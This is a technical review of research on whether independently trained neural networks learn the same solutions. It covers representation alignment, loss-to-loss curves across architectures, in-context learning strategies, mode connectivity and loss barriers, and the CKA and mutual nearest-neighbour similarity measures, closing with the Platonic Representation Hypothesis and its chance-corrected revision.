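Experiments partly support the alignment theory. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed MNIST images. Every pair of layers became aligned, both in linear networks and in those with tanh activations. Two vision transformers of different sizes, trained on ImageNet, were clearly but imperfectly aligned.

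For real models, Ziyin and Chuang cite a score of about 0.2 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities among inputs and equals 1 for perfect alignment. The low score is unsurprising. In the linear theory, any layer can match any other because the middle layers only rotate the representation, but real networks need their middle layers to do more than rotate it.

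### What the procedure and the objective each decide

Shi and colleagues prove two theorems about which criteria for sameness independent runs will reliably meet. The first explains why, in their results, pairs of linear autoencoders trained with plain gradient descent never had matching distances, no matter how much data they had.

In an autoencoder with one unit, the encoder multiplies its input by e and the decoder multiplies the result by w, so a perfect copy requires ew = 1. The starting weights set the difference e² − w², and gradient flow never changes it. If the difference is 0, e ends at 1, and if it is 3, e ends at about 1.8. With many units, such differences stretch the representation more in some directions than in others, so two runs produce different distances between the same inputs, however much data they use.

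Shi and colleagues prove that weight decay removes the disagreement, as does tying the weights so that the decoder mirrors the encoder. Starting from very small weights nearly removes it, because the difference is then close to zero. In their experiments, tied weights and small starting weights made agreement reliable at the same sample sizes as weight decay. At those sample sizes, runs under every training procedure also agreed reliably on which subspace the representation occupies, a weaker criterion.

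The other theorem concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and different ones to unrelated inputs. It compares two common objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. In an idealised model with a finite set of inputs and unlimited data, a squared distance of D under InfoNCE becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

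under the spectral loss, where e is now the base of natural logarithms and t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Their order stays the same, so every input keeps its nearest neighbours, but the largest is now only 1.6 times the smallest instead of 4 times.

Even in this idealised model, agreement needs a lot of data. Shi and colleagues compared how the two objectives ordered the distances among eight inputs. None of 96 pairs of runs agreed completely on the order at sample sizes up to about 270 million, but 94 did at about 17 billion. The networks still disagreed on relative distances at about a trillion samples.

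Shi and colleagues also tested ordinary image networks on CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of small synthetic images. These networks don't meet the assumptions of either theorem, and several predictions failed.

- With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances at 250,000 images, as the theory suggests.
- Without weight decay, they expected unreliable agreement on nearest neighbours, but all 96 pairs agreed at 250,000 images.
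- They expected small starting weights to work nearly as well as weight decay, but under momentum, a common optimiser setting that carries part of each step into the next, they did not.
- Networks trained with the two contrastive objectives disagreed even on nearest neighbours in all 64 pairs at 500,000 images. Allowing for any change that preserves the order of distances removed only 15% of the mismatch left after a linear adjustment, against 100% in an artificial case built to fit the theorem.

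Some evidence outside the theory therefore suggests that weight decay helps. Only the theory supports the claim that different objectives still produce the same neighbours, so a forecast for real networks should not rely on that claim.

### Forecasting layers from the structure of the data

The structure of the data can also help forecast where in a network two representations will be most similar. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of artificial languages from four-level grammars. Both languages in a pair share the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels.

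For such data, the best way to predict the next token is an algorithm called belief propagation, which works up from the observed tokens to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next token. If a network carries out one step per layer, its representations of translations of the same sentence should be most similar in the middle layers, where the shared symbols are.

Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, and the similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels. The similarity also appeared between two transformers each trained on only one of the languages. The theory matches the results approximately, and Doshi and colleagues set one constant, the rate at which the network discards information it has used, to a value that fitted the trained models better.

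Even for these grammars, the data do not always single out one algorithm. A shortcut can replace the whole downward pass with one final step. The trained transformers' representations were consistent with either the full algorithm or the shortcut, depending on the amount of data and how often sentences mixed the two languages. Doshi and colleagues trained only transformers on these languages, so their results don't show whether an SSM would organise its layers the same way.

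### Large language models: the data move the curve

For models trained on ordinary text, nobody can list the solutions, but researchers can measure how much each design choice changes performance. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. The points for a given training setup fall along a curve of the form

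L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the setup can reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer usually moved it only slightly. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect. The architectures included a transformer (Llama) and an SSM (Mamba). The table gives average losses on the test tasks for models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training.

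| Pretraining data | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching from FineWeb-Edu to either of the other datasets raised the average loss by 0.64 to 0.87, while switching architecture changed it by at most 0.16. The architectures differed more on some individual tests. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that dataset, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

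Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the architectures may be learning very similar representations, but leave the question open. Their results let us forecast one model's test losses from another's if both train on the same data and reach the same training loss. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the models work the same way internally.

One reason is that a loss is an average. If one model gives the right answers to two questions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, their average losses are identical even though they succeed on different questions. A model can also have a predictable loss without being able to do the task. Mamba's losses on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the curve although its accuracy never rose above chance. Two models can therefore have the same loss on ARC-Challenge without either having a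 mechanism for answering the questions.

The tests may also miss the tasks on which the designs differ, such as Arda and colleagues' task of retrieving items by label. Short multiple-choice questions rarely require this kind of retrieval. Even if two models gave identical outputs on every test, their hidden layers could differ as much as those of A and C.

The finding may not extend to every architecture. Llama, Mamba and the GPT models in the study use all their weights for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that making such models sparser does not consistently improve or worsen their reasoning performance. It also cites earlier evidence that extra experts help memorisation more than reasoning. *Holistic Scaling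 Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) fits its laws to about 670 models using pretraining loss alone, and leaves open how far its recommendations apply to other tasks. For these designs, equal pretraining loss may not reliably predict even equal test performance.

### Predicting a strategy from data diversity

Researchers can forecast more about how a model will solve a task if they know the candidate strategies in advance. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input text without changing its weights.

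In one task, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Each sequence comes from one of D urns that the model meets repeatedly in training. It could memorise the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it could estimate the urn's proportions from only the balls drawn so far.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and the model has seen two red balls and one blue. The memorising strategy gives the first urn a probability of 90%, so it predicts red with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The generalising strategy treats all proportions as equally likely beforehand and predicts red with probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%, so researchers can tell the two strategies apart from outputs alone.

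Wurgaft and colleagues predict the balance between them from the number of urns D and the number of training steps N:

log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training data. ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate ΔK, they compress the code and data that each strategy needs, raise each compressed size to a power β, and take the difference. The constants α, β and γ depend on the task and the network. The model's predicted output is an average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by these odds.

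Early in training, the penalty outweighs the memorising strategy's advantage in loss, and the model generalises. As N grows, that advantage can overtake the penalty, and the model shifts to memorising. With more urns, the memorising strategy is more complex and the shift comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty while ΔL stayed the same would make the shift take four times as long. When there are so many urns that the two strategies give nearly the same predictions, the shift may never happen.

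For each of 72 combinations of task and model settings, the researchers fitted the formula's three constants to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs and also tested it on conditions not used for fitting. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on a regression task and matched 92% of their answers on a classification task. On the urn task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97.

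The width of a transformer's feedforward layers, which process each position separately, still matters. Transformers with wider feedforward layers had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more readily. A wide and a narrow network trained on the same data should behave alike far from the boundary between the strategies, but near it one may memorise while the other generalises. A forecast of agreement is least reliable near the boundary because the change there is abrupt.

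Wurgaft and colleagues tested only transformers, on tasks with two leading strategies and on sequences like those in training. Finding the boundary between strategies for an SSM would first require some trial runs to fit its own constants. Even then, the formula would predict which strategy the SSM's outputs resemble, but not how its layers implement that strategy.

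## Forecasting from the loss landscape: mode connectivity

Wurgaft and colleagues could forecast a network's strategy because they knew the candidates in advance. Researchers usually don't, but they can still study where trained solutions lie relative to one another in weight space. If all the runs of an architecture end in one connected region of low loss, their solutions may be variants of one another, but if the runs end in separate regions, the solution each one reaches may depend on its seed.

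### Measuring a barrier

The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of the weights. For a network with two weights, one could draw it as a relief map on which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. A path between two trained networks, A and B, is a continuous series of weight settings that leads from one to the other. On the straight path, the network a fraction λ of the way along has the weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, where θ_A and θ_B list all the weights of A and B. The loss barrier on this path is

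B = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ((1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)) ]

where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. The part after the minus sign is the loss we would expect if it changed evenly from one end to the other. If A has a loss of 0.2, B has 0.4 and the network halfway between them has 0.9, the rise at that point is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Two networks are mode connected if some path between them has almost no barrier, and linearly mode connected if the straight path has almost none.

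For example, suppose a network with two hidden ReLU units adds up their activations and must output |x|, the absolute value of x, for the inputs 1 and −1. In network A, the first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second by −1, so the first responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Network B has the same units in the opposite order. Both networks output |x| exactly, so their loss is 0. A quarter of the way from A to B, the multipliers are 0.5 and −0.5, the output is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. Halfway along, both multipliers are 0, the output is 0, and the squared error is 1. The barrier is therefore 1, although A and B differ only in the order of their units.

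Reordering the units leaves the function unchanged because the readout adds up their contributions, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x). If the readout weights differ, each weight has to move with its unit. Swapping B's units back turns B into A, and the barrier disappears.

A path can also go around a barrier if the network has a spare unit. With only two units, A cannot change into B without error, because each multiplier has to pass through 0, and the other unit cannot respond to both inputs alone. A third unit with a readout weight of 0 can take on any multiplier without affecting the output. It can copy the first unit and gradually replace it, which frees the first unit to change sign and replace the second. The second can then change sign and replace the third. The loss stays at 0 throughout, but the path has several bends. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter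 Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result by Şimşek and colleagues that, in a network of the smallest sufficient size, one extra unit per layer connects all the reorderings of a solution.

### From curved paths to reordered units

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. concurrently found curved paths of nearly constant loss between image classifiers trained from different random weights. The straight paths between the same networks crossed barriers of higher loss. One way to find a low-loss curve is to bend the path towards a third set of weights, then train those weights until the loss is low all along the curve.

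When two runs shared the start of their training, a straight path without barriers connected their solutions. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They measured the error at 30 points along the line between the finished copies, and counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

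When the copies shared nothing but their starting weights, only the smallest network passed the test. For the others, the error along the line rose to that of random guessing. But copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, were connected if they had shared the first 3% of training. Copies of the larger ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, had to share the first 20%. Copies that split later had less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two of the architectures with a full-length training run after the split. The results barely changed.

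This gives a forecast partway through training rather than before it. After a fifth of a ResNet-50 run, one can expect the network to end up in the same connected region regardless of the remaining randomness. The experiment doesn't cover runs with different starting weights.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the order of the units explains the barriers between those runs. As *REPAIR* (2022) states it, the solutions that SGD finds in a sufficiently wide network almost all belong to one set, and any two members have almost no barrier between them after a suitable reordering of their units. Testing this requires finding such an ordering, but a three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10^3498 possible orderings.

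*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three ways to search. The first runs both networks on the same data and pairs up the units whose activations are most alike, layer by layer. The second uses no data and looks for the order that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. Finding the exact best order is impractical in networks of more than two layers, because reordering one layer changes the inputs to the next. The algorithm therefore finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The third method searches directly for an order that gives the averaged network a low loss, and it works best but is much slower.

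Git Re-Basin used these methods to produce the first straight path without a loss barrier between independently trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10. The networks had to be 32 times the usual width for ResNet-20, and a barrier remained on ImageNet. The paper also constructs a pair of solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect in this way. SGD doesn't normally find such solutions, so connectivity depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

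*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of the conjecture and supports an intermediate one, in which a single reordering of neurons connects two runs at every matching stage of training. This is stronger than finding a separate reordering for each pair of checkpoints, but finding that single reordering still requires training both networks.

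### What later work can tell before training

In very simple networks, researchers can count the separate regions of solutions from the architecture alone. Suppose a network multiplies its input by three weights in turn and must return the input unchanged, so that w1w2w3 = 1. No weight can be 0, and either none or two must be negative, which makes four regions. Adding a skip connection that adds the original input after the second weight changes the condition to w3(w1w2 + 1) = 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that this leaves three regions. Nobody can make such a count for a large nonlinear network, but some rougher guides now exist.

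Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that independently trained networks connect without any reordering of their units if the networks are wide enough. When the researchers averaged the networks' weights, accuracy fell by 2.7 points for ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, and by 1.3 points for VGG-11, another image classifier, at 16 times its usual width. Reordering the units first gave larger average drops, of 5.1 and 7.0 points, though these varied a lot. The loss barrier also came close to zero, but only after the researchers rescaled the averaged network's outputs.

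The |x| example shows why rescaling helps. Suppose the network has four hidden units, and A uses the first two while B uses the last two. Averaging halves both the multiplier and the readout weight of every unit, so each network contributes a quarter of its usual output. The sum is |x|/2, and doubling it gives |x|. In a classifier, the rescaling doesn't change which class gets the highest score. Ito and colleagues show that real wide networks behave approximately like this at every layer if they were trained with enough weight decay. Builders choose the width and the weight decay before training, so they can use them to predict connectivity.

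**Fixed differences between units.** In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) ask when a given unit will take the same role in every run. In an ordinary layer, the units are interchangeable, so the random starting weights determine which unit takes which role. A designer can make the units unequal by building fixed random numbers into the layer. Suppose the first unit's multiplier is 1 plus a trainable weight, and the second's is −1 plus a trainable weight. Network A, with multipliers of 1 and −1, then needs trainable weights of 0 and 0, while network B, with the multipliers swapped, needs −2 and 2. Weight decay will favour A whatever the seed, because A's trainable weights are smaller.

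The data can undo this effect. If a designer cuts a unit off from one pixel but neighbouring pixels carry the same information, the unit can still do the same job as the others, perhaps with little extra weight. For the first layer, the designer can calculate before training how much extra weight swapping roles would require, using the design and a sample of the data. This isn't possible for later layers because their inputs are representations that the network has yet to learn.

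In a mixture-of-experts model, a gate scores the experts for each input and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Reordering the experts together with their scores, or adding the same number to every score, doesn't change the output. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) that, under some technical conditions, the gate has no other symmetries. They also built a matching algorithm and found straight low-loss paths between independently trained models in several variants of the architecture. The architecture determines which reorderings to search, but finding out whether one of them removes the loss barrier between two models requires training them.

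The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two common optimisers, AdamW and Muon. With weight decay, AdamW tends towards solutions with a limit on the largest single weight, and Muon towards solutions with a limit on how much any weight matrix can stretch its input. The paper proves that, for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, each optimiser's set of permitted solutions is connected if the network is wide enough. Whether the two sets overlap depends on the data and the weight decay. In one narrow network, they lie in separate regions with a barrier between them.

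For Muon, the sufficient width is four times the number of ways a unit can be on for some training examples and off for the rest. That number can be enormous for real data, so the theorem offers little direct guidance for practical models. In GPT-2 models, AdamW and Muon left visibly different patterns in the weight matrices. The straight path between two solutions from the same optimiser had a large loss barrier, but another path between them kept the loss low and preserved that optimiser's pattern throughout. A low-loss path also joined AdamW solutions to Muon solutions, and along it one pattern gradually changed into the other. A comparison of two architectures should therefore use the same optimiser for both, or it will mix the effects of architecture and optimiser.

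### Does a barrier mean a different mechanism?

The best evidence that barriers can separate different ways of solving a task comes from the 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues trained. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) evaluated the straight path between every pair of runs on ordinary test sentences and recorded the highest barrier on any stretch of it. They then grouped the runs into two clusters, with low barriers between runs in the same cluster.

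The harder test used sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses the first one's words but does not follow from it. The 12 runs in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on it, and none got above about 16%, while the larger cluster averaged 30.1%. On the ordinary test, the averages were close, at 83.9% and 84.4%. The smaller cluster seems to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger one takes some account of grammar. Two BERT runs chosen at random fall in the same cluster 79% of the time, which also serves as a baseline because the runs differed only in their seeds.

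Juneja and colleagues used the Git Re-Basin methods to check whether reordering units would remove the barriers. They found that the units already matched best in their original order, as one might expect of runs that start from the same pretrained weights. On a second task, spotting duplicate questions, runs near the middle of a cluster moved further towards its centre as training continued. It might therefore be possible to forecast early in training which strategy a run will end with.

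The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On the harder test for duplicate questions, the clusters' average scores were close, at 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters. The plain distance between two runs' weights also predicted behaviour well, so the barrier itself may not be the relevant factor.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They consider two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, and its position indicated the correct class. Because networks tend to learn simple rules, those trained with the boxes relied on them, while those trained without them used the pictured object. A curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but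 no straight path did, even after their neurons were reordered.

They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two solutions, even after reordering, their mechanisms must differ. They prove this for a small network on simplified data and test it on larger networks by fine-tuning them (training them further on new data). They took networks trained with boxes in 60% of the images and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, creates a barrier between the old and new weights and also trains the network to represent images similarly with and without a box. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent.

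| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class indicated by the box, so a high score means that the network still relies on the box. Ordinary fine-tuning barely reduced that reliance, though accuracy on clean images looked fine. The connectivity-based method removed it, but because that method also directly trains the network not to rely on the box, its success only partly supports the conjecture.

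Even if the conjecture is true, its converse is false. Lubana and colleagues point out that any two solutions of a linear equation are joined by a straight path of solutions. In the earlier case, x1 and x2 are equal throughout the training data, so a network can succeed by using either one. If the network has no hidden layer and outputs w1x1 + w2x2, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training data perfectly, and so does every weighted average of them. There is therefore no barrier between the two networks, even though one uses only x1 and the other only x2.

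The results of Ito and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in wide networks. If the averaged network works as an ensemble, combining the answers of two complete networks, then a low barrier only requires both answers to be good. One network could get the correct answer by recognising shapes and the other by recognising backgrounds. Ito and colleagues did not test networks with deliberately different mechanisms, so their results do not demonstrate this case. But the possibility makes the absence of a barrier weak evidence of a shared mechanism in sufficiently wide networks.

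The presence of a barrier is hard to interpret too. Ordinary-width ResNet-20 runs keep a barrier even after reordering, which could mean that their mechanisms differ or that the search didn't find the right order. Lubana and colleagues also define a network's mechanism by the parts of the input it depends on, so two networks could share a mechanism and still compute the answer in different steps.

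### Different architectures share no weight space

None of this extends directly to networks with different architectures, because their weights have no common coordinates. Researchers cannot, for example, interpolate between the weights of a transformer and a Mamba model to measure a loss barrier.

Connectivity can still provide a baseline for each architecture. If BERT runs learn the larger cluster's strategy 88% of the time, a second architecture that always learned it would match BERT in 88% of pairs. But researchers would have to test the second architecture's behaviour to find out what it learns, because its weights cannot belong to a BERT cluster.

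Another option is to describe the landscape around each solution with a single number, which needs no shared coordinates. The best-developed example is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower for solutions in broader basins. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain its role in Bayesian learning, where the probability of a solution depends on both its loss and its complexity. With n training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the smallest value of

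n × loss + λ log n

where λ is now the coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The simple solution is preferable up to about 49,000 examples, and the complex one after that.

SGD does not necessarily choose solutions as a Bayesian learner would, and researchers estimate the coefficient around already trained weights. Networks with different mechanisms can also have the same coefficient. In the example with equal inputs, the network that reads x1 and the one that reads x2 have the same coefficient by symmetry. None of the landscape studies described here used the coefficient, or any similar statistic, to forecast whether two architectures would agree. Juneja and colleagues tested sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a solution, within one architecture and found that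 it was a poor guide to which strategy a run had learned.

### Comparing training paths by their predictions

Networks of any design can be compared through their outputs if they answer the same questions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, describe each network by the probabilities it gives to every class for every image. The distance between two networks is the average over images of

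−log Σ √(p(c) q(c))

where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities that they give to class c, and the sum runs over the classes. If one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is about 0.51. Identical predictions have a distance of 0.

As a network trains, it traces a path through this space, from near-equal probabilities for all classes towards the correct labels. Some networks learn faster than others, so Mao and colleagues compare them at equal progress towards the labels rather than after equal numbers of steps. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, including fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs, and saved 151,407 snapshots.

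The space has 450,000 dimensions, but three captured 76% of the structure of the distances between snapshots, by the paper's measure. In that sense, all the networks trained along one low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Part of the similarity is unsurprising, since the networks start in nearly the same place and nearly all end close to the labels of the training images.

Within the manifold, architecture separated the paths most, followed by the optimiser and batch size, while different starting weights had little effect. Convolutional networks formed one group, and fully connected networks and transformers another. The architectures differed more on test images, where networks of one design tended to make the same mistakes. This method can therefore detect differences that average losses, such as those Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared, would hide.

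A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one, only faster, so a small trial run of each architecture may show, with little compute, how far apart the full-sized versions' predictions will be. Mao and colleagues could also recover most of the distances from as few as 50 images. This forecast covers only outputs, so two networks that give identical predictions by different mechanisms have a distance of 0 at every stage.

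## Comparing internal representations

Two networks can make the same predictions through different computations, so researchers also compare their hidden layers. The layers may have different widths, and a unit in one has no fixed counterpart in the other, so researchers run both networks on the same inputs and compare which inputs each layer represents as similar. With 1,000 inputs, each layer produces a 1,000-by-1,000 table of similarities or distances, whether it has 50 units or 5,000.

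Two layers can have the same table even if they divide the same information among their units differently. Suppose one layer holds a value x in a single unit, and another spreads it over two units that hold 0.6x and 0.8x. The distance between any two inputs is the same in both, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

### Two ways to score a match

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. First, subtract from each unit its average activation over all the inputs. Then let K_A(i, j) be the dot product of the activations that inputs i and j produce in network A, and K_B(i, j) the same for network B. The score is

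CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to an overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) depends only on which inputs are close together. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in network A, the score is

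mKNN = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the inputs that are in both sets.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose networks P, Q and R each have one hidden unit, which takes these values for six photographs:

| Photograph | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Car 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
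| Car 2 | 21 | 23 | 21 |
| Car 3 | 23 | 21 | 1,000 |

With one unit per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between two columns. The values for P and Q both average 11.33. Their deviations from that average, multiplied photograph by photograph, add up to 601.3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 609.3. CKA is therefore (601.3 / 609.3)² = 0.97. With k = 1, mKNN compares each photograph's nearest neighbour in the two networks. The nearest neighbour of dog 1 is dog 2 in P but dog 3 in Q. The other five photographs also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so mKNN is 0.

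| Comparison | CKA | mKNN, k = 1 | mKNN, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| P and R | 0.29 | 1 | 0.83 |

P and Q both separate dogs from cars but arrange the photographs within each group differently. The large gap between the groups accounts for almost all of CKA. With k = 2, each photograph's nearest neighbours are the other two in its group, so mKNN rises from 0 to 1. R keeps every nearest neighbour that P has, but its extreme value for car 3 lowers CKA to 0.29. Anyone forecasting that two networks will have similar representations therefore has to specify which score they mean and, for mKNN, the value of k and the number of inputs.

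### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used mKNN to support their hypothesis that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even if they train on different data, with different objectives, or on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text). The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which in the hypothesis correspond to images and text.

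Researchers tested 78 image models, including convolutional networks and transformers, on 19 image tasks, then used 1,000 photographs to compare the representations of models with similar ability. The models that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. But 49 of the 78 models shared one architecture and objective and differed in their training images, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

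Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They ran the image models on the pictures and the language models on the captions, then checked whether neighbouring pictures had neighbouring captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image models more closely. But the score reached only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

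They give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.
- If a best representation exists, larger models can get closer to it, whatever their architecture.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues argue that this preference grows with size.

If these reasons hold, predictions that models will agree should be most reliable for large, general models. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that small networks trained on one narrow task may never converge on similar representations.

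They also derive convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one caption. Certain contrastive learners there give two observations a similarity of

log [P(a given b) / P(a)]

plus a constant, where P(a given b) is the probability of a occurring near b. If dogs appear near leads eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8, or about 2.1, whether the learner sees pictures or captions. Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. A belief in free speech, for example, is easy to write down but hard to photograph.

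Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They considered it too strict, because the exact similarity of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Much of the later dispute is about whether they were right to move away from CKA.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can appear more alike when they are not. One is width. In a comparison with many units and few inputs, some units correlate by accident, so unrelated layers have a CKA above 0. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all random pairings of the inputs:

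average chance CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions over which each layer's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each have an effective dimension of 100 score about 0.10 by chance, and two that each have an effective dimension of 500 score about 0.49.

The chance level for mKNN is k/(n − 1), because each of an input's k neighbours in one network has that probability of being among its k neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,001 inputs, this is 0.01, however wide the layers are. Chance was about the same for the Wikipedia comparison, so a score of 0.16 was far above it.

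The other false alarm comes from depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks should match, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs. If each pair of unrelated layers had an independent 1% chance of a high score, at least one pair would score high 76% of the time, compared with 4% for two 2-layer networks. Real layers are not independent, which reduces the inflation. Still, when Gröger and colleagues generated random, unrelated layers, the best CKA was higher for 128-layer models than for 2-layer ones.

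Their correction estimates the chance level by shuffling the inputs:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and compute the score exactly as you plan to report it, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers. This breaks the pairing, so any remaining similarity is accidental.
3. Compute the score again, including the search.
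4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 200.
5. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled scores in order from lowest to highest. The 191st of these 201 scores is the cut-off, c, which leaves about 5% of them above it.
6. If the real score s is above c, report (s − c)/(1 − c). Otherwise, report 0.

A score of 0.6 with a cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1. There are 720 ways to order the six photographs, and 32 of these (4.4%) give P and Q a CKA at least as high as the correct order does, so their CKA of 0.97 is only just significant at the 5% level.

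Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while mKNN's stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but found no such agreement on the distances between neighbours. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

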